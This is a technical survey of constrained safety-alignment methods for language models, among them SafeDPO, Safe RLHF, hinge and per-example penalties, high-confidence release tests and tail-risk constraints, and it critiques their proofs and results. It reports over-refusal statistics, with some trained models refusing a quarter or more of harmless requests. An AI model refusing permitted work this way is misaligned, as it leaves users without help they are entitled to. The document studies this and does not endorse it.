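A competing method's paper, from May 2026, objects that Δ has no basis in the original problem. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, call it a heuristic and show how to derive a term of the same form. They subtract a finite penalty C from the reward of every unsafe response, which gives an optimal policy proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − C · s)/β)

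where s is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The ratio of two probabilities under this policy depends on the reference policy, people's helpfulness preferences and the safety labels. Training can then try to match the model's ratio to this target, and there is a whole family of losses for doing so. The logistic member has the formula of SafeDPO's loss, with C in place of Δ.

In this derivation, the margin is a penalty on unsafe responses that changes the optimum. If the safe and unsafe responses in the earlier example are equally helpful and β = 0.1, a penalty of 0.3 produces exactly the 3-nat gain. A penalty of 10 produces a 100-nat gain, which makes the unsafe response so unlikely that the difference from Kim and colleagues' ideal policy no longer matters.

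The derivation doesn't fully account for SafeDPO, however, because it assumes the original helpfulness labels. Suppose 70% of people find the unsafe response more helpful. With those labels and C = 10, the loss is lowest when βρ, measured in favour of the safe response, is 10 + log(0.3/0.7), or about 9.2. After SafeDPO's swap, every label favours the safe response, and the loss keeps falling as βρ grows, with or without a margin. In practice, Nguyen and colleagues also swap and discard pairs, because a large C makes their training unstable. They explain where a term like Δ could come from, but its best size still has to be found by experiment.

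They ran such an experiment on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, using a member of the family that puts more weight on mixed pairs than the logistic loss does. They tested eight penalties from 5 to 50, and a penalty of 30 gave the best balance. Smaller penalties left too many unsafe answers, and penalties of 40 or more also lowered the share of harmless answers. Putting much more weight on mixed pairs made both safety and helpfulness collapse. At the best settings, the method scored above SafeDPO on both measures for this model and for one with 3 billion parameters. The range of useful penalties is specific to their loss, so it doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' advice to keep Δ between 0 and 10.

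### Refusals and falling likelihoods in eight models

The widest comparison dates from September 2026. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, started from eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and taught each to follow instructions. They then trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF with DPO, SafeDPO, their own method Suan, or IPO, which uses a squared loss to hold the gap near a fixed target. These are averages over the eight models, calculated from their results:

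| Training | Successful harmful requests (HarmBench) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | Harmless requests refused (OR-Bench) | Answer quality, 1–5 (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.30 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.15 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

DPO and SafeDPO blocked the most harmful requests, but they also refused far more harmless requests than Suan did. Suan let through more than twice as many harmful requests as either method, so the "superior safety alignment" claimed in its abstract holds only for the overall balance between blocking harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Suan's clearest advantage is over IPO, which refused about as many harmless requests but complied with more than twice as many harmful ones.

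SafeDPO also damaged some models badly. It cut Gemma-2's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 64% to 33%, while DPO cut it to 58%. Cherednichenko and Klypa note that attack results mean little when answer quality has collapsed, because a model can be harmless simply because it writes nonsense.

Cherednichenko and Klypa also tracked how likely the preferred responses were during training on Gemma-2. Under both DPO and SafeDPO, these responses became much less likely than under the reference policy. This is the likelihood displacement in the last row of the 3-nat example, where training widens the gap without making the safe answers more likely. They published this measurement for only one of the eight models, so it can't show that displacement causes over-refusal in general.

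Suan's loss has a term designed to prevent the fall:

−log σ(log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) + τ) + β · R

R is zero when both responses have their reference probabilities, and it rises when either probability changes. In the 3-nat example, R is about 0.85 if the safe response stays at 0.1 and about 2.5 if both responses become rare, although the DPO loss is the same in both cases. But R measures distance from the reference policy, not harm, and it is lowest, at about 0.57, for the policy that gives the unsafe response 80 times in 1,000.

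Suan adds τ, which it calls a margin, where SafeDPO subtracts Δ. At Suan's setting of τ = 1, the factor that scales the training step is 0.27 instead of 0.5 when the two responses are equally likely. Suan therefore makes smaller updates on pairs that are already in the right order, while SafeDPO makes larger updates on every mixed pair.

The comparison favours Suan in one respect, because Cherednichenko and Klypa chose its settings by testing Llama-3.1 on three of the evaluation benchmarks but ran the other methods with the default settings from the papers that introduced them. Those defaults may not suit the new set-up, where they trained small add-on matrices at a peak learning rate of 0.0002, compared with the 0.000001 that Kim and colleagues used for SafeDPO. Add-on matrices usually need higher rates, but a constant push like SafeDPO's could do more damage when the steps are large.

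The two studies also disagree on whether DPO or SafeDPO refuses more safe prompts. On XSTest, Kim and colleagues found that SafeDPO refused 12.4% of safe prompts, against 4.0% for DPO trained on harmlessness. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's eight-model comparison, DPO refused more on average, 25.3% against 17.7%, and SafeDPO refused more only on Gemma-2. Cherednichenko and Klypa built their DPO data by pairing safe responses with unsafe ones, whereas Kim and colleagues' harmlessness data also included ranked pairs in which both responses had the same safety label. Over-refusal therefore seems to depend on the choice of pairs and the training settings at least as much as on the margin.

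## Experiments with penalties above a harm threshold

A penalty based on a cost model can limit how harmful the likely responses are, which training on pairs doesn't do. Most methods of this kind build on Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023), which maximises the average reward subject to a limit d on the average cost.

Its cost model learns from people's harm rankings and safety labels together. If a is the more harmful response in a pair and b the other, the loss for the pair is

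−log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s_a · C(a)) − log σ(s_b · C(b))

where s is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term puts the two costs in the right order. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

Dai and colleagues then train the policy with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, on the average cost. They divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, so a large multiplier changes the balance between reward and cost without making the training steps larger.

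### What a limit on the average permits

Take the earlier example of two responses with costs of −10 and 5 and a limit of zero. The table shows the penalty under each method and how much the objective improves when one of the costs falls by one unit:

| Method | Penalty | Gain from lowering −10 to −11 | Gain from lowering 5 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrange multiplier | −2.5λ | 0.5λ | 0.5λ |
| Hinge on the average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
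| Average of the hinges | 2.5λ | 0 | 0.5λ |

Only the average of the hinge penalties focuses training on the harmful response. The Lagrange multiplier λ gives the costs of both responses equal weight, and that weight falls because the average cost of −2.5 is below the limit.

Even when the hinge on the average is active, training can remove the penalty without changing the harmful response. If the safe response has a cost of −4 instead of −10, the average is 0.5 and the penalty applies. Training can remove it by lowering the harmful response's cost from 5 to 4, or equally well by lowering the safe response's cost from −4 to −5.

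Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) got a similar result in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Llama-2-7B with a limit of zero on the average cost and scored five responses to each of 2,000 prompts. With λ = 1, the average reward was 2.90 and the average cost was −9.47. With λ = 0.4, the reward rose to 4.26 and the cost to −0.58. They call the second model optimal because its average reward is higher and its average cost is still within the limit. But its costs had a standard deviation of 16.70, so if they were roughly normally distributed, about 49% of its responses were above zero, the cost model's boundary for unsafe text.

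### A hinge on every response

Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization, penalises the average of the hinges. Their proof that this is equivalent to a limit on every response assumes that λ has no upper bound, but in practice they capped it at 15 for one model and 80 for another. After each training step, λ rises in proportion to the batch's average hinge, and it never falls. At their rate of 0.1, an average hinge of 2.5 adds 0.25 per step, so λ would go from 1 to 15 in 56 steps.

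The training steps also differ from the theory. PPO, the reinforcement learning method used here, works with advantages, which measure how much better or worse a response turned out than expected. A harmful response can have a lower cost than expected, so a hinge on the advantage would miss it. The algorithm therefore splits each batch by the actual cost. Responses with a cost of zero or less train the policy only on reward, while those above zero train it on

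(reward objective − λ · cost objective)/(1 + λ)

Safe RLHF applies the same division to the whole batch, which preserves the balance between reward and cost, but here it applies only to the unsafe part. Before separate scaling factors are applied, cost has 94% of the weight in that part with λ = 15 and 99% with λ = 80. Raising λ without limit would therefore only remove the reward term from unsafe responses, whereas the proof requires the penalty to outweigh everything else in the batch.

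### What Rectified Policy Optimization achieved

The most direct test of safety compensation used Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following version of Llama 2. Peng and colleagues chose three sets of training prompts, for which the model's average cost was above, near and below zero, and trained the model five times on each set. Where the average was already below zero, nearly half of the responses were still unsafe. Near the end of training, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under Rectified Policy Optimization. These figures come from the same cost model that both methods used in training.

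The main experiments used two base models and added GPT-4o as a second judge:

| Base model and training | Average cost | Change in reward | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | 6.24 | – | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | −0.71 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Rectified Policy Optimization | −13.85 | +1.01 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, instructions only | 7.51 | – | 41.59% | 21.98% |
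| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | −1.20 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Rectified Policy Optimization | −12.43 | +0.16 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

On Alpaca-7B, the two methods have similar average costs, but the cost model classifies 3.9% of responses as unsafe with the per-response hinge and 9.4% with Safe RLHF. One would expect this pattern if the hinge reduces compensation.

Most of the drop from 96.08% to 72.03% comes from the change in prompts, not from disagreement between the judges. The cost model scored answers to prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the source of the training data. GPT-4o scored answers to 100 of those prompts and to about 400 from four other sets. It rated 94.0% of the answers safe on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and about 67% on the others. The lowest share, 49%, was on prompts about everyday physical dangers, such as one asking for a reason to hold soda in your mouth for an hour to remove plaque. For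 Safe RLHF, the shares were 81.0% on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and about 44% on the others.

The comparison with Safe RLHF doesn't isolate the effect of the hinge, although Peng and colleagues treat it as if it does. For Alpaca-7B, they compared their model with one that Dai and colleagues had released, not with a new one trained under matching conditions. They trained Llama 3.2-3B with both methods themselves, but used a policy learning rate 2.5 times higher for their own method. When GPT-4o directly compared the Llama models' answers to the familiar prompts, each method won 42% of the time.

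### The theorem behind Certifiable Safe RLHF

Pandit and colleagues keep the limit on the average, but replace the adjustable multiplier with a hinge and a fixed weight. Their theorem covers the objective without the KL term:

average reward − λ · max(0, average cost − d)

Suppose every reward lies between −R_max and R_max. The theorem states that if λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy under this formula has an average cost of at most d + ε. Its average reward is also at least as high as that of the best policy within the limit. The argument can be rebuilt as follows:

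1. Let A be the best policy within the limit. It pays no penalty, so its score is its average reward.
2. Let B be the policy with the highest penalised score, and let its excess be the amount by which its average cost exceeds d, or zero if it doesn't. Since B scores at least as high as A, B's reward − λ · excess ≥ A's reward.
3. The excess is never negative, so B's reward is at least as high as A's.
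4. Rearranging step 2 gives excess ≤ (B's reward − A's reward)/λ.

If rewards run from 0 to R_max, the difference in step 4 is at most R_max, and the stated weight is enough. But if they run from −R_max to R_max, the difference can be as large as 2R_max. The last step of the published proof assumes that A's reward isn't negative, but the theorem doesn't require this.

A small example shows that the stated weight can fail. Let R_max be 1 and ε be 0.1, so the stated weight is λ = 10. Suppose there are only two possible responses. The first has a reward of −1 and a cost exactly at the limit, and the second has a reward of 1 and a cost 0.15 above the limit. Always giving the second response scores 1 − 10 × 0.15 = −0.5, which is higher than −1, so the best policy exceeds the limit by more than ε. With λ = 20, the second response scores −2, and the first becomes the better choice. For the theorem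 to hold, λ must therefore be at least 2R_max/ε, or more precisely the range of the rewards divided by ε.

Actual training includes the KL term, which changes both conclusions. The permitted excess grows by β times A's KL divergence, divided by λ. The reward minus the KL term must be at least as high as A's, but the reward alone need not be.

Pandit and colleagues used a penalty weight of λ = 20 and didn't estimate R_max. Their settings clip scores only beyond 50. If rewards ranged from −50 to 50, keeping the excess within 0.05 would require a weight of 2,000. With a weight of 20, the theorem would allow an excess of 5, but their costs run only from 0 to 1. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about the models they trained. They also state that the method enforces safety in expectation, not for each response.

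The theorem also gives no reason to expect a hinge to do better than a multiplier. For ideal policies, a large enough hinge on the average and a Lagrange multiplier at its optimal value solve the same problem. If one method produces safer models with the same cost model and limit, the difference must come from how training proceeds.

One such difference is that the algorithm applies the hinge to the average cost of each small batch, because it can't compute the average over all prompts. If responses with costs of −10 and 5 fall in the same batch, the penalty is zero. If they fall in separate batches, the harmful one has a penalty of 5. Smaller batches therefore make the method behave more like a hinge on every response.

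Pandit and colleagues list values of −0.4 and −0.5 for the limit d, which is puzzling because their costs can't be negative. Every batch would exceed such a limit, so the hinge would act as a linear penalty on every batch. They may have used the opposite sign convention, or applied the limit to the cost model's raw output before converting it to a probability. With the sign reversed, a limit of 0.5 on the average probability would be very loose, since half of the responses could score 1 if the rest scored 0.

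### A new cost model and a new penalty

Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model as well as the penalty. Their cost model is a Llama 2 chat model trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, with no ranking of pairs. They argue that ranking can push a safe response's cost above zero just because another response is safer. In their example, the safest response has a fixed cost of −0.9, and the ranking terms raise the cost of a second safe response to 0.1.

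The example overstates the conflict because the first cost can also change in real training. With costs of −5 and −2, both responses are on the safe side and in the right order, and all the loss terms are small. A cost model with limited capacity or too little training may still make the mistake the paper describes.

On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past safety training, the policy trained with Certifiable Safe RLHF gave 106 safe responses and the one trained with Safe RLHF gave 22. The new cost model was used to score the responses. It had also been used to train the first policy but not the second, so the comparison favours Certifiable Safe RLHF.

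Human judges also preferred the new method, but by a smaller margin. They compared answers to 1,172 prompts, some of them jailbreaks. On harmlessness, they preferred Certifiable Safe RLHF 677 times and Safe RLHF 455 times, with 40 ties. On helpfulness, the count was 602 to 503, with 67 ties. Counting a tie as half a win, the win rates are about 59% and 54%, so the abstract's "approximately 60%" for both overstates the results. Against SACPO, which applies DPO for one goal and then the other, its win rates were 60% for helpfulness and 52% for harmlessness.

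The revised paper has an ablation that separates the effects of the two changes. Pandit and colleagues trained a policy with each combination of cost model and penalty, then tested each policy on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. People and WildGuard, a safety classifier from another research group, judged the responses.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe, by people | Safe and helpful, by people | Safe, by WildGuard |
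|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrange multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Hinge | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New | Lagrange multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New | Hinge | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

In the human evaluations, the hinge adds 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and 20.5 with the new one. The new cost model adds 14 points with a multiplier and 24 with the hinge. On prompts from the researchers' own collection, the corresponding gains are 6.3 and 18.3 points for the hinge, and 11.3 and 23.3 for the new cost model. Both changes seem to help, the new cost model slightly more, and they seem to help most when combined.

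This is better evidence than the comparison of 106 with 22, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the hinge. The "hinge" rows also replace an adjustable multiplier with a fixed weight of 20. The table has no row with a fixed weight on the ordinary signed cost, which would show whether the flat part of the hinge matters. The cost models also use different scales, so the same multiplier doesn't have the same strength with both. With 200 prompts, a difference of 10 points is only about twice its standard error, before accounting for any variation between training runs.

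The experiments on the penalty weight λ are less informative. When λ varied between 3 and 10 during training, nearly half of the previously unsafe jailbreak responses fell below the 0.5 threshold. With λ fixed at 30, all responses did, but many had low rewards because the penalty also suppressed useful answers near the threshold. Pandit and colleagues chose λ = 20 as a compromise.

They also use a hinge after training, to choose among ten responses to the same prompt. The program picks the response with the highest value of

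reward − λ · max(0, cost − d)

This applies the limit to a single response. If at least one of the ten is within the limit and λ is large enough for the range of rewards, the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most ε. A human expert judged the chosen responses to 80 prompts and found 76 safe with Certifiable Safe RLHF and 49 with Safe RLHF. However, the hinge is hardly necessary for selection alone, because a program that already has all ten costs can discard the responses above the limit and take the most helpful of the rest.

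### A separate multiplier for each training example

A single weight applies equally to all examples, although some are much harder to bring within a limit than others. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) give each training example its own multiplier. They use supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from fixed texts rather than from scores on responses it generates.

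In their safety experiment, the model should stay close to a helpful but unsafe reference model on ordinary instructions. For each harmful prompt, the probability of a given refusal must be above one threshold, and for each harmless prompt it must be below another. Because these limits apply to probabilities, they constrain the model more than a required gap between two responses would. If a model refuses a prompt at least 90% of the time, all its other responses to that prompt, harmful or not, have a combined probability of at most 10%.

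Let v be the amount by which an example exceeds its limit, negative if it has slack. The penalty for that example is

α · max(0, v + λ/(2α))² − λ²/(4α)

where λ is the example's own multiplier and α is a fixed weight. This is a squared hinge with a movable corner. When λ is zero, the corner is at the limit, as in an ordinary squared penalty. As λ rises, the corner moves to the safe side, and the slope at the limit becomes λ. In the earlier problem of making x as large as possible with a limit of 1, λ = 1 gives exactly x = 1 for any positive α.

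Some limits may be impossible to meet, for instance because a label is wrong. Hounie and colleagues therefore propose a relaxed version that lets each example exceed its limit by a slack variable u, with a penalty of β · u². They point out that the soft-margin support vector machine also allows slack, but with a penalty proportional to u, which produces the ordinary hinge.

One experiment compared three ways of training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on safety data. The second column of the table shows the average constraint loss over the worst 5% of test examples, which is a CVaR. The third shows the divergence from the helpful reference model.

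| Training | Worst 5% | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Limit on the average | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Limit on each example | 0.09 | 0.19 |

With a limit on each example, the model refused all the harmful test prompts, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with a limit on the average across examples lowered the win rate by 9%. In a separate experiment on ranking search results, tightening the average limit or raising the fixed weight reduced moderate violations but left the largest ones almost unchanged.

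In a third task, deciding when to call an outside tool, replacing the average limit with separate limits improved the worst 5% from 18 to 9.4. The main objective was slightly worse, at 7.5 instead of 7, though the difference was within the uncertainty. The claim that separate limits also improve the objective therefore holds in only two of the three tasks.

The fixed-weight method here applies one weight to the whole loss, with no flat part, so we can't tell from the results how a fixed hinge on each example would have performed. Some baselines also look weak. SafeDPO produced harmless answers to only 45% to 47% of PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, with wide variation between runs, while Kim and colleagues reported 97.2% for their own 7-billion-parameter model. The base models and training data differ, but a gap this large suggests that SafeDPO's settings didn't suit this experiment.

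Each multiplier also belongs to one training example, so a new prompt has none. Hounie and colleagues observed lower violations on test data but leave a bound for new prompts to future work.

### Methods that keep the multiplier

The main alternatives to hinge penalties are primal-dual methods, which alternately update the policy and the multiplier λ. Newer versions replace the reinforcement learning in Safe RLHF with DPO. Liu and colleagues score each response by its reward minus λ times its cost, relabel the preference pairs using those scores, run DPO on them, and then raise or lower λ according to the average cost. Their method still requires a reward model and a cost model.

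Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, avoid both. They first run ordinary DPO on helpfulness data, which yields a model whose probabilities reveal the difference in reward between any two responses. They then train a second model on pairs ranked by harm. For the ideal policy at a given λ, every pair satisfies

β · (difference in log-ratios) = difference in reward − λ · difference in cost

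where the log-ratio compares the policy's probability for a response with the reference policy's. If the more harmful response has a reward 1 higher and a cost 3 higher, λ = 2 gives 1 − 6 = −5, so the policy should make that response much less likely. Training adjusts the second model until the cost differences implied by this equation fit people's rankings.

The theorem bounds how far the average cost can exceed zero. One part of the bound comes from adjusting the multiplier and shrinks as the number of rounds, K, grows. If costs lie between −10 and 10 and the multiplier starts at a suitable value, this part is 20/√K times an unspecified constant. It is therefore 2 times the constant after 100 rounds and 0.2 times the constant after 10,000, and each round involves training a model. The other parts come from estimating costs and from gaps in the preference data.

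The assumptions are strong. People's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model, some policy must have an average cost strictly below the cost limit, and the researchers must know an upper limit related to the best multiplier. The analysis treats each combination of prompt and response as a separate table entry, and the bound grows with the number of entries. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one prompt has about a billion possible two-token responses. Another factor in the bound grows exponentially with the largest possible cost and is about 22,000 when that cost is 10. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, so single rounds may exceed the cost limit by more.

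Du and colleagues kept λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4 in most experiments and dropped the proof's restrictions on the policy. A second version started from the model with λ = 2 and adjusted the multiplier, using an existing cost model instead of human labels. This took less than an hour of extra training and noticeably improved the results. On PKU-SafeRLHF, both versions scored below the third release of Safe RLHF, which takes much more memory to train. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, both did better than every other method tested.

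A multiplier can also work without retraining. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* samples responses from an unchanged model and gives more weight to those with a high reward minus λ times the harm score, where λ is the multiplier. The weighted average harm score never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the smallest λ that meets the limit. The method then uses the same formula to choose among new responses. Because λ is set using a small set of calibration prompts, the average harm score may exceed the limit if users ask riskier questions.

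## Statistical safety tests and limits on tail risk

A penalty influences training, but it doesn't show whether the finished model meets the limit. Developers can check this by testing the model on prompts not used in training.

### A test that can refuse to release a model

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), proposed a general design for this, now called the Seldonian framework. The user supplies a measure g, which is positive when behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated failure probability δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

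probability(g(returned model) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

It may also return "No Solution Found", which counts as acceptable.

An earlier paper on the framework, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), compares it with an ordinary penalty in simulated diabetes treatment. A standard algorithm penalised low blood sugar in its objective but still often proposed treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm proposed no such treatments in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data.

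High-Confidence Safe RLHF, by Chittepu and colleagues, applies the framework to language models. It uses a reward model and a cost model, as Safe RLHF does, and has four steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set. One experiment used 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for safety.
2. Train the model to maximise reward under a deliberately pessimistic limit: average cost + K · (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ, where τ is the real limit.
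3. Let the finished model answer the m safety prompts, score the answers with the cost model, and calculate the upper bound: average cost + t · (standard deviation)/√m.
4. Release the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The factor K is 4t/√B + 2t/√m, where B is the training batch size and t comes from Student's t distribution. For 90% confidence with a large sample, t is about 1.28. Chittepu and colleagues found by experiment that the multipliers 4 and 2 gave a good balance between safety and helpfulness.

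Suppose the costs have a standard deviation of 10, the limit is zero, the batch contains 128 responses and the safety set contains 4,000. Then K is about 0.5, so the training target is an average cost of −5, although an average of about −0.2 is enough to pass the test. The training target is stricter because training checks the cost repeatedly on the same data, which can make a model look safer than it is.

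The method enforces the pessimistic limit with a Lagrange multiplier, so it contains no hinge. But the test doesn't depend on the training method, so developers could also apply it to a model trained with a hinge penalty.

### What the guarantee covers

The procedure fails only if it releases a model whose true average cost is over the limit. In that case, the calculated bound must be below the true average, which happens with probability at most δ.

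This limits how often the whole procedure fails, not the share of released models that are unsafe. Suppose 100 training runs produce 90 models slightly over the limit and 10 far below it. With δ = 0.1, about 9 of the 90 could pass by luck, along with the 10 safe models. Nearly half of the released models would then be unsafe, although the procedure failed in only 9 of 100 runs.

The bound also assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed. This is usually reasonable with 4,000 responses, but it can fail when some costs are very rare and very large. Suppose almost every response costs −1 and one in 10,000 costs 20,000. The true average is about +1, but there is a 67% chance that the safety set contains none of the high-cost responses, in which case every measured cost is −1 and the model passes. Cost models rarely give such extreme scores, though real harms can be this unequal.

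Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version of the test that uses Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume normality and requires only that the lowest and highest possible costs be known. With costs between −20 and 20, 4,000 responses and δ = 0.1, this version adds 0.68 to the average cost, while the t-test adds 0.20 if the standard deviation is 10. In the example with rare disasters, it would add about 340, so the model would fail.

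Another assumption is that users' prompts come from the same source as the safety prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can weaken if harmful requests become more common or people rephrase them to avoid detection.

The guarantee is about the average score from the cost model, so safety compensation is still possible. A zero score is also harder to interpret than in Safe RLHF, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on rankings and dropped the terms that use safety labels. Adding the same number to every cost leaves the ranking loss unchanged, so training on this loss does not make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe. A limit of zero on the average therefore has no fixed meaning until someone compares the scores with safety labels.

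### An error in the printed test

The published algorithm omits the limit τ from its test. Chittepu and colleagues define g as the average cost minus τ, but the algorithm calculates the upper bound from the raw costs and compares it with zero. The test matches the definition only when τ = 0. With τ = −9, a model with an average cost of −5 could pass the published test while exceeding the limit by 4. The proof also omits τ, because it treats each raw cost as an unbiased estimate of g.

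Subtracting τ from each cost, or comparing the bound with τ instead of zero, fixes this. The guarantee then holds for any limit chosen in advance.

### What the trials show

Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Each time, they drew 1,000 training examples by resampling their data. All 30 models passed the safety test and met the limit on a large separate set of prompts.

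If the trials were independent, 30 successes would give a 95% upper bound of about 9.5% on the failure rate, since 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. That is just enough to support the promised 10%. But the resampled training sets overlap, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that from 30 independent trials. The test also never had to reject a model, so the result shows that the pessimistic training produced models within the limit but gives little evidence of how well the test catches models just over it.

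A second experiment used Llama 3.2-3B and five different limits, with a single trial for each:

| Limit τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | missed | missed |
| High-Confidence Safe RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |

This pattern is expected from a method that aims below its limit, but one trial per limit can't establish a failure rate for either method. The trials also don't separate the effect of the test from the effect of the pessimistic training. Safe RLHF might also have met all five limits if its target had been set a few points below each one.

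GPT-4o-mini also compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. With Llama 3.2-3B, High-Confidence Safe RLHF won on harmlessness by 46 to 29, with 25 ties, and on helpfulness by 55 to 30, with 15 ties. The harmlessness lead falls just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, while the helpfulness lead is clearer.

### Retraining until the test passes

Each time developers change something and try again after "No Solution Found", an unsafe model gets another chance to pass by luck. They are likely to retry when the training run was expensive. Suppose every attempt produces a model just over the limit, and each test uses fresh prompts and has a 10% chance of a false pass. After ten attempts, the chance that at least one unsafe model has passed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

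The proof also stops applying if developers look at the failures, adjust the training to fix them, and test the model again on the same safety prompts. The safety set has then become training data, so the model is no longer independent of the prompts that test it.

Developers can avoid the first problem by fixing the number of attempts in advance and dividing δ among them. With ten attempts at 1% each, the total risk of releasing an unsafe model is again at most 10%. This makes the test only slightly stricter. With 4,000 fresh prompts per attempt and a standard deviation of 10, the average cost has to be below −0.37 instead of −0.20.

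### When the average is fine and the tail is not

A model can pass a test of its average cost and still behave very badly in its worst cases. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) measured this in three simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode. In one task, constrained policy optimisation had an average cost of 19, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139, so the other nine tenths must have averaged about 5.7. The worst tenth for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier averaged 229 in the same task. In the other two tasks, the worst tenths averaged between 246 and 455, and no policy in the comparison kept its worst-tenth average within the limit.

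The average over the worst tenth is the CVaR at α = 0.1, and with Rockafellar and Uryasev's hinge formula, developers can test the tail the same way they test the average. The formula takes a minimum over t, so any fixed t gives an upper bound on the CVaR. If developers choose t before looking at the safety set, they can replace each cost with t + max(0, cost − t)/α and run the test from High-Confidence Safe RLHF on the results.

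The bound is less precise than a bound on the average. For the earlier ten costs (seven zeros, 1, 4 and 10), with α = 0.2 and t = 1, the transformed costs are eight ones, 16 and 46. Their average is 7, which is the CVaR, and their standard deviation is about 13.7, compared with 3.1 for the original costs. With the same number of prompts, the test must therefore add a margin about 4.5 times as large to the average. The assumption of normality is also more doubtful, because a few bad responses determine most of the result.

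### A hinge over quantile gaps

Training can also target the tail directly. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduced Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance, which compares the new policy's whole distribution of costs with the reference policy's. Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of responses stays at or below, so the worst tenth of responses starts at Q(0.9). The new policy's costs are stochastically smaller if its Q(q) is no higher than the reference policy's at every q.

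That condition is hard to optimise, so the method uses a hinge on the gap at each quantile:

average over q of max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) ≥ κ

This hinge measures improvement. It is positive where the new policy has a lower cost and zero where it has a higher one, so the constraint ignores any quantile that gets worse. An example with four equally large groups of responses, sorted by cost, makes the consequence clear:

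| Group | Reference cost | New cost | Improvement | Deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best quarter | −2 | −14 | 12 | 0 |
| Second quarter | 0 | −14 | 14 | 0 |
| Third quarter | 2 | −12 | 14 | 0 |
| Worst quarter | 4 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Average | 1 | −5 | 10 | 4 |

With κ = 10, the new policy meets the constraint even though the cost of its worst quarter has risen from 4 to 20. The average cost has fallen by only 10 − 4 = 6, so the policy would fail a requirement to lower the average by 10. The average improvement is always at least as large as the fall in average cost, so the unweighted constraint is looser than the limit on the average that it is meant to replace.

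The weighted form gives some quantiles more influence. For the CVaR over the worst tenth, the weight is 10 for that tenth and zero elsewhere. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues prove that

fall in weighted risk = weighted improvement − weighted deterioration

This holds for the average, CVaR and other "spectral" risk measures, which are weighted averages of the quantiles with more weight on worse outcomes. Meeting the constraint guarantees a fall of κ only if the deterioration, which the paper calls the reverse violation, is zero. The paper states this condition and reports that the reverse violation usually approaches zero late in training, but the constraint doesn't force it to. A penalty on max(0, Q_new(q) − Q_ref(q)) would target the reverse violation directly.

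If the deterioration does vanish, the unweighted constraint is identical to a limit on the average. Any advantage over Safe RLHF should then come from the weights, and the experiments mostly fit this. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each weighting and κ = 10. The reference policy's average cost was about zero, so they gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10. GPT-4o-mini then judged which model's answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench were less harmful:

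| Weighting | Safe, by cost model | HarmBench: wins, ties, losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, worst tenth | 97% | 28.6%, 46.5%, 24.9% |
| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | 28.0%, 52.2%, 19.9% |
| Power | 96% ± 1 | 30.4%, 48.9%, 20.7% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7%, 49.7%, 25.5% |
| Linear | 94% ± 3 | 34.2%, 37.0%, 28.9% |
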